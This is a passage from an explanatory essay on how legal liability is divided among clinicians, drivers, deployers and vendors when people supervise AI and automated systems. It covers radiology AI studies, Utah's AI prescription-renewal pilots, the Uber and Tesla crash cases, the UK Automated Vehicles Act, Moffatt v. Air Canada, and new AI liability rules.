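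It is realistic for half of an AI's alarms to be false. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared radiologists with AI services on scans for bleeding in the brain. The AI detected about 96 per cent of the bleeds but also flagged about 13 per cent of the scans that had none. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a bleed, the AI would flag 96 of them and 114 patients without one, so a competent radiologist would have to overrule more than half of its flags. A jury that hears only about the one decision that went wrong will get a poor idea of her judgment.

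The same team then tested whether a radiologist could protect herself from blame by reading the scan before she saw the AI's answer. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, published in Nature Health in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 participants one of two versions of the brain-bleed story, both with the AI correctly flagging the scan. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53 per cent when she read it once before the flag and again after it.

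The second reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign that she had formed her own view and then reconsidered it, but more than half still sided against her. Reading every scan twice also takes time, which hospitals often hope AI will save.

Real juries might decide differently. The participants read a short story and answered alone, while jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. A real patient must also prove that earlier treatment would have helped, which the participants did not have to consider. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, so a hospital's lawyers may care more about what they expect a jury to do. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses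 the abnormality. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, determine liability in some legal systems. The experiments are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit.

### Do doctors catch the AI's mistakes?

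A doctor can correct an AI system's mistake only if she notices it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20 per cent of the time, and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

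The radiologists in the brain-bleed study did much better. They diagnosed all 45 bleeds that the AI missed, and the AI detected all 12 that they missed. The study took place during ordinary emergency work and did not plant errors, so it can't show how much the AI's answers swayed the radiologists. A bleed may also be easier to recognise than the difference between two ratings on a mammogram. How well doctors supervise AI evidently depends a good deal on the task and their experience, and a hospital should probably not count on a junior doctor to catch the software's errors.

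Holding people accountable can make them check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using students who flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those who were not. Being accountable for other parts of the task did not help. The evidence from professionals is weaker. In an earlier study of airline pilots by some of the same researchers, telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, though pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often.

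Malpractice law might reduce automation bias if it held doctors accountable for accuracy, but the mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with the AI than on one who wrongly agreed with it. A radiologist who expects that treatment has a reason to agree with the AI even when she doubts it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, told Penn State that the penalty for disagreeing is too high, and that patients suffer unnecessary tests and worry as a result. In the example of 1,000 scans, a radiologist who never overruled the AI would send 114 healthy patients for follow-up.

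### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing what happens when doctors no longer review every case, as they did in the radiology experiments. Its Office of AI Policy can agree with a company to suspend particular state rules temporarily, and in January 2026 the telehealth company Doctronic launched the first such pilot for prescriptions. Its AI agent renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The agent confirms the patient's identity, checks a photograph of the pill bottle against a pharmacy database, and asks about side effects and other medicines. It then sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The original list of roughly 190 drugs included antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances.

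The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Both sides had signed it in October 2025, despite its title. Doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached the pharmacy and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they would check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first step to require 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs.

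Utah agreed not to penalise Doctronic for doing work that normally requires a licence, but it preserved patients' right to sue. Each prescription renewal carries the name of a doctor who works for Doctronic. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't discipline a doctor who relied on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A doctor who reviews a renewal before it goes out is more than the named prescriber, so this protection probably doesn't cover a careless review. Doctors who are less involved are therefore less exposed to discipline, which seems fair. But the clause binds only the licensing division, so a patient could still sue a doctor over a prescription she never saw.

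The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says more simply that a licensed doctor is responsible for what the tool does and that the licensing standards that apply to her are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the clause in Doctronic's agreement. The office also says that, before enrolling patients, companies must insure themselves against malpractice claims arising from the AI or show that they can cover such claims from their own funds. It does not specify a minimum amount, and a start-up that relies on its own funds can pay only what it has left when a claim arrives.

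Doctronic bought a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to Fortune (2026), and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". David Nau, a pharmacy professor, said in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that Doctronic had acknowledged that both the company and its doctors are liable. However, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm caused by its products, according to a commentary by the law professor Michelle Mello, summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

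Doctronic told Fortune that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time, but that figure refers only to treatment plans. The proposal attached to Doctronic's agreement traces it to a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included both of the company's founders. In that study, the AI's top diagnosis matched the doctors' in only 81 per cent of cases.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Per 1,000 requests, that is 720 recommended renewals, about 65 of which the first doctor would have questioned. A second doctor often approved the renewal, and at least one of the two approved 97 per cent of the recommendations, leaving about 22 that neither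 approved. Those doctors wanted more information, so the 22 are not necessarily dangerous mistakes. But once doctors review renewals after they are issued, patients may already have the pills by the time a doctor questions one. After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

For a second renewal pilot, run by the psychiatric company Legion Health, the Utah Office of AI Policy set minimum rates of agreement between doctors and the AI: more than 98 per cent in the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent in the next 1,000. Doctronic's original agreement required it to report such rates but set no minimum.

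The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected in April to the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals. It argued that each renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient may need a new dose or have developed a side effect, and complained that nobody had consulted it. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a doctor, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, one of them a treatment for irregular heartbeat, and set up a working group with the board.

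### Acne prescriptions, with less review at each stage

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI chooses a new treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The AI then scores the acne and picks from eight creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so an error will usually do much less harm than one involving a blood thinner.

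A doctor's name appears on every prescription, whether or not she has seen it, and a patient can sue for malpractice at every stage. The kind of carelessness the patient could plausibly accuse a doctor of changes from stage to stage. The right-hand column below applies ordinary negligence principles, since the pilot's rules don't divide liability by stage.

| Nolla's patients | When a doctor reviews | Likely complaint against a doctor |
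|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before the prescription goes out | She approved an unsuitable treatment |
| Next 400 | Weekly, after it has gone out | She missed the error, or found it and was slow to act |
| All later patients | Monthly, for at least 10% of prescriptions | She accepted unsafe rules for the AI, or ignored a pattern of errors |

During the first stage, the reviewing doctor is in much the same position as a lawyer who signs a brief, because she sees the case and can refuse to approve it. The Office of AI Policy calls for two independent doctors to approve each prescription at this stage in pilots like Nolla's. By the last stage, up to nine in ten prescriptions go out without any doctor seeing them. If the rules never required a doctor to check one of those prescriptions, a claim against her for failing to check it would be hard to prove. The patient would do better to sue the company,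 which designed the AI and must have insurance or its own money to pay claims.

The early reviews are useful evidence but can't rule out rare errors. If doctors find no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A monthly check of one prescription in ten will also miss most individual mistakes. The state has added a quicker safeguard that suspends the AI's independence and sends every case back to a doctor after a severe adverse event, but by then a patient has already been harmed. These checks are probably reasonable for acne creams but would be harder to defend for heart drugs.

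Before winning approval, Nolla met the medical board, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This oversight gives the reviewers some independence from Nolla, whose costs rise whenever they reject a prescription.

### Doctor, hospital or vendor

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, stated in an April 2024 report that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. She should be able to explain why she followed a recommendation, and should record her reasons when she departs from one. Doctronic's proposal cites the report's call for regulators and innovators to work together, but the Federation had in mind a doctor who considers each recommendation, and a named prescriber who never sees the case cannot give reasons for following one.

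The Federation's position doesn't resolve the double bind, though a written reason would at least give jurors something besides the outcome to judge. The position suits a specialist who has time to think and can overrule the software, but it suits a doctor much less well if her hospital chose the software and set how many scans she must read in a day. Hospitals can test a product on their own patients, compare its error rates across departments and stop using it, but a single radiologist can't easily do any of these things. A hospital is usually vicariously liable for doctors it employs, but many American doctors who work in hospitals are not employees, so their patients may have to show that the hospital itself was careless.

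The case for holding the vendor liable is strongest when no doctor reviews the output. The vendor knows most about how the system fails, can correct a fault for every patient at once, and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. The American Medical Association has argued that developers of autonomous systems should accept and insure against liability for the systems' failures. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complained to Utah that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. Some legal proposals would go further and make vendors pay for defective software even without proof of carelessness.

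Vendors can answer that a doctor sometimes knows things their software does not, such as that a patient tends to understate his symptoms. If the vendor paid for every injury, doctors who review cases would have less reason to use that knowledge. This is a good argument for leaving some liability with doctors who examine the patient or the scan, but not for holding a doctor liable for a prescription she had no chance to examine.

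Insurance does not fully protect the doctor whose name is on the prescription. American insurers must report malpractice payments made on behalf of a named doctor to a federal database, which hospitals check before they let a doctor treat patients there. If a patient sues both her and the company, the company's insurer might pay the whole settlement, but she could still have an entry in the database for a case she never saw.

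## Drivers who supervise automated cars

The person in the driver's seat of an automated car can steer or brake to correct the car's errors, but in an emergency she may have only a second or two to do so. American courts have already had to decide how to divide the fault for a fatal crash between that person and the company that built the automation. The UK has passed a law that will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how some cars drive themselves.

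### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which was in control at the time. Uber's rules required the safety driver behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and the system and to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

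The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
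| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
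| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design did not account for jaywalkers. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the safety driver to step in during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

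Even an alert at that point would have come too late to stop the car. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the police estimated the car could on that road. At 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, the car travels 30 metres before she brakes and another 22 while it stops. To stop in time, she has to notice the pedestrian at least 2.6 seconds before the car would hit them, so she must already be watching the road.

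The car's inward-facing camera showed Vasquez looking down about six seconds before the crash and looking up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's screen and had not used either of her phones until she called for help, according to Connecticut Public (2018). But her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

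The NTSB listed Vasquez's distraction first in its account of the cause, but it also faulted Uber for failing to assess risks, oversee its drivers or deal with their tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It rarely checked camera footage that could have shown which drivers were looking at their phones. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

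Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 the prosecutor of a neighbouring county, who had taken over the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

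### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Vasquez fits Elish's concept less well than the operators at Three Mile Island do. The gauges there misled the operators, but nothing prevented Vasquez from looking at the road. She also meets Matthias's conditions for blame better than the payments manager does, because she knew that watching was her job and could have put the phone away and stopped the car.

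However, Uber had good reason to expect this kind of failure. The NTSB called long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the habit of relaxing when a machine usually gets things right. The test car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a route that Vasquez had already completed once that night. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time, though it could have taken either step earlier.

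A person can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although Uber had designed the system, removed the second driver and neglected the footage. This resembles a moral crumple zone. But Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state within days, the NTSB criticised the company in detail, and Uber paid the family compensation. This outcome is roughly what one would expect when blame attaches to a person's conduct and civil liability falls on the party with money.

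### Benavides v. Tesla: the facts

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami compared a driver's fault with Tesla's in a case about the company's Autopilot system. Neither the plea nor the settlement in Tempe had required a jury to make such a comparison. Autopilot can steer within a lane and adjust the car's speed to the traffic, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and is therefore its supervisor.

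The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

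McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at 62 mph gave him about 11 seconds. He also admitted that stopping at signs was his job and not the car's. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to brake for a parked car. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but the car did not warn him or apply its emergency brakes.

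Tesla also had records of how McGee supervised the system. In the three months he owned the car, it turned Autopilot off 23 times because he was not paying attention (a "strikeout"). He had learned that he could turn it back on by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. When he crashed, he had already had one strikeout that day and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla did not retrain him or seriously restrict his use of the feature.

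Tesla warned in its manual that the steering feature was meant only for highways and other limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a country road. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that General Motors already restricted its rival system to suitable roads.

### How the jury divided the fault

The jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla and deter similar conduct. The other $129 million was compensation. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of that:

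Tesla's share = 0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

With the punitive damages, Tesla owed about $243 million, nearly three quarters of the total, although it had only a third of the fault. McGee's share came to about $86 million, but the verdict did not require him to pay it because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled before the trial (Fortune, 2025). Electrek (2026) adds that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have owed less than that.

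Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the driver in that case had been drinking, whereas the victims in *Benavides* were bystanders. A jury can award nothing to a driver it blames for his own crash, but Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen to trust Autopilot.

Both sides accepted that McGee was better able than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. If only those seconds mattered, he would be the least-cost avoider. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial because an injury can have several substantial causes, and Tesla had made its choices long before. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested that Tesla could have disabled the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts. Unlike McGee, Tesla's engineers could have considered that change without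 time pressure and applied it to every car.

The evidence of causation had weaknesses. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and one had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator, and that any safety feature may make a few reckless people bolder while protecting many others. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Tesla left the feature available to someone with 23 strikeouts.

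Car makers have long blamed drivers for crashes. Kroll and colleagues write that before Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the industry treated crashes as isolated cases of human recklessness. McGee was reckless, and the jury gave him most of the fault, but it didn't accept his recklessness as the whole explanation.

### What Tesla had told the public

A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, and compared the driver to a lift operator.

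There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's remarks had influenced his purchase. Tesla's marketing still mattered to whether the company had a duty to warn drivers. A manufacturer need not warn people about an obvious danger, but Bloom thought that, given what Tesla and Musk had said, a jury could reasonably decide that an ordinary buyer would not find it obvious that Autopilot could not be relied on to avoid a collision. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself, but they would be dangerous if they acted on that belief.

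Bloom classed the messages on the car's screen as instructions rather than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention the risk of injury or death. The manual did mention that risk, but McGee had not read the manual, and a jury could find that Tesla had made it too hard to reach. A vendor that relies on a warning therefore has to consider whether the supervisor will see it.

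She dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, nevertheless sees the case as a warning that marketing which seems to promise too much can expose a company to punitive damages.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department adopted the findings in December 2025, but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it dropped the sales suspension.

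By then Tesla was selling the more advanced product as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The added word describes the product more accurately. It also helps Tesla in court, because a driver who stops watching would find it hard to claim she wasn't told that she was the supervisor.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and in November was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

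Business groups support Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a company that adds one safety feature should not become liable for leaving out others, because otherwise companies will stop adding such features. It gives the example of automatic braking for objects outside the lane, which might make cars brake for hazards that aren't there. Uber tried to solve a similar problem with its one-second delay. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. It is hard to test either prediction with a single verdict.

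The punitive damages are probably the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another fatal Autopilot case, which Tesla considers nearly identical. Tesla also argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes after the division of fault, which would limit them to about $128 million. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensation would be $387 million, too high to reduce the award. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the whole judgment or, failing that, cap punitive damages at three times compensation. A smaller punitive award would not by itself change the jury's 67–33 division of fault.

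### The UK's user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the driver's duty to supervise, at least in some cars. The government will authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for these cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. This company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

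While such a car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge has not committed a driving offence. The regulator can instead investigate the company, fine it, order it to put things right, or withdraw the authorisation. The company and its managers can also commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false safety information.

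The car may ask the user-in-charge to take over, a request the Act calls a transition demand. The demand must be clear and give her enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. Her immunity ends when she takes control or when the time runs out, whichever comes first. If she does not respond, the car must still be able to deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping. An international regulation on automated lane-keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond, whereas Vasquez got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

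Throughout the journey, the user-in-charge must also be qualified and fit to drive, so she cannot be drunk, and she must remain able to respond to a demand. She is still responsible for matters such as insurance, the condition of the car and children's seat belts. The immunity covers criminal offences. An earlier law, from 2018, deals with compensation by making the car's insurer pay the victims of a crash that the car causes while driving itself, and it lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims do not first have to prove that the software was defective.

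Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both depended on a person watching the road, so the government could not have authorised them, and Vasquez and McGee would still have been drivers in law. The Act gives immunity only where no supervisor is needed, so it doesn't excuse supervisors who fail to watch the road. It also makes it a crime to market an unauthorised system in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. Nobody can rely on the immunity yet, because the government plans to bring the main scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

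### From cars to office agents

Office reviewers usually have far more time than drivers, because a payment can wait in a queue until the next morning, while a car cannot stop on a busy road for its driver to think. The payments manager had only twenty seconds because the finance director set that limit. A deployer that makes its reviewers rely on quick reactions therefore has less excuse than a car company. Similarly, a reviewer who had an hour has less excuse than a driver who had two seconds.

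The law also treats physical injury differently from financial loss. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo could use product liability law because their claims involved physical injury, and Tesla could not rely on a disclaimer because they had never signed a contract with it. The restaurant lost only money, which product liability usually does not cover, and the bookkeeping firm had agreed to the vendor's terms. A court might find the vendor a third at fault for the £41,500 payment and still have no legal basis for making it pay.

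Office approval software can log how long a reviewer spends on each payment, much as Tesla records strikeouts. If the log showed that the payments manager had been approving payments in four seconds each for three months, she would look careless, but so would a finance director who had the log and did nothing. Uber had similar information in footage it had not watched.

The UK's approach is harder to copy because no regulator tests bookkeeping agents and certifies that they need no supervision. A bookkeeping firm could still adopt part of it by promising not to discipline staff for payments the agent made alone, provided they responded properly whenever it alerted them. This would work only if the agent alerted them at the right times. In Tempe, the car kept reclassifying Herzberg for several seconds without producing an alert, and an agent that misreads an invoice may show no sign of uncertainty.

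## How courts and legislators assign responsibility for agents

The UK needed a new Act to move responsibility for an automated car's driving from the driver to a company, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for its chatbot under ordinary negligence law.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, posted on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel.

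In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), who decided the case for the tribunal, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline's argument would probably have failed even if Moffatt had spoken to a person, because the airline would have been vicariously liable for that person's carelessness.

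Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The decision therefore does not make companies pay for every wrong answer. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so a company with good test records might have done better.

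Moffatt won C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the overpaid fares plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers did not discuss who had set up the chatbot or who should have checked its answers. Moffatt did not need to identify those people because the airline could pay.

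### Software as an instrument

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, does not count a computer program as an agent in this sense. Dickinson Wright explains that it treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't argue that its software was acting for its own purposes, as it sometimes can about an employee.

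This works well for contracts. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can make a binding contract even if no person reviews the deal. Singapore's courts reached a similar result in *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a glitch led trading software to exchange cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades after considering what the programmer had known and intended. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by a senior official at Singapore's government technology agency, points out that this software always did exactly what its code specified. A court might not find a programmer's intention behind an AI agent's purchase.

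The instrument view is less helpful to someone who suffers a loss because of a careless error. Because vicarious liability doesn't extend to software, a firm that replaced a clerk with a carefully chosen agent might owe nothing for an error it would have had to pay for if the clerk had made it.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) cites one attempt to close this gap, law professor Mihailis Diamantis's "labor model" of corporate liability. Under this model, a company would be liable for software it substantially controls and benefits from, as if the software were an employee. The restaurant could then recover damages from the firm without proving that the payments manager did anything wrong, so it would have less reason to attack her conduct.

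Vicarious liability usually depends on an employee's wrongdoing, so courts applying it to AI agents would need a standard for what counts as carelessness in software. They could compare an agent that misreads an invoice with a competent clerk, but they would have no obvious comparison for an agent that searches thousands of accounts for a pattern no clerk would have looked for.

Herbosch argues that existing law needs only targeted changes, because AI mostly resembles other products. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American manufacturers are generally liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were, whereas a design defect claim often requires proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. The change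 would therefore move some responsibility from deployers to vendors.

LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents themselves without giving them rights. An agent could then literally break competition law. But an agent has no money of its own, so its victims would still need a person or company to pay them.

Ordinary agency law can already apply to the vendor, because the vendor is a legal person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. A vendor's contract with the employer does not settle such a claim, because the applicant never signed it.

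### Four rules compared

Legislators have begun writing rules specifically for AI or software. Of the four rules below, two are law but did not yet apply in early December 2026, and one is only a proposal.

| Rule | Status | Who answers, and for what | The individual supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Anyone sued over harm from AI they developed, modified or used loses one defence | Loses the same defence if someone sues her |
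| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Adopted, with these duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Vendors and deployers must make human oversight of high-risk AI possible and assign people to do it | Must receive training, authority and support |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers must compensate people for injury and some damage to property and data | Not liable under the Directive, but may be under national law |
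| US AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed | Operators and developers would be liable for hacking by agents | Might count as an operator |

### California removes an excuse

In California lawsuits over harm from AI, AB 316 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) treats this kind of statute as support for the view that the people and organisations behind an agent are generally accountable for it.

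AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other legal wrong, and the defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The maker of Matthias's elevator, for example, could argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure that stranded the executive, even though the law bars it from arguing that the elevator acted on its own. Judges will have to distinguish between these two similar arguments.

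The word "used" in AB 316 is broad enough to include an individual employee. If the restaurant sued the payments manager in California, she couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but she could show that her screen had omitted the amount. The vendor could try to reduce its share of the fault by citing her approval. AB 316 doesn't specify how a jury should divide fault among her, her firm and the vendor. The restaurant would have more reason to sue the firm, and another California law generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs.

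### The EU's rules for overseers

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily, including software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Software that pays a restaurant's suppliers would not normally qualify. Article 14 requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

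Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Suppose a company uses an agent to sort job applications and has a recruiter review the rejections. The company would break the rule if she had no power to reverse a rejection, or if nobody had taught her how the agent worked. The Act sets no minimum time for each review, but the company would have trouble showing that it had supported her properly if it allowed her only twenty seconds.

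The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. From those dates, a deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

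The recruiter does not become liable under the Act just because her employer has named her as the overseer. Her legal exposure depends on employment law and national negligence law, and her training could count against her. If she had taken a course on the agent's known faults and then ignored one, she would struggle to argue that she didn't know about it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people harmed by AI claim compensation for fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

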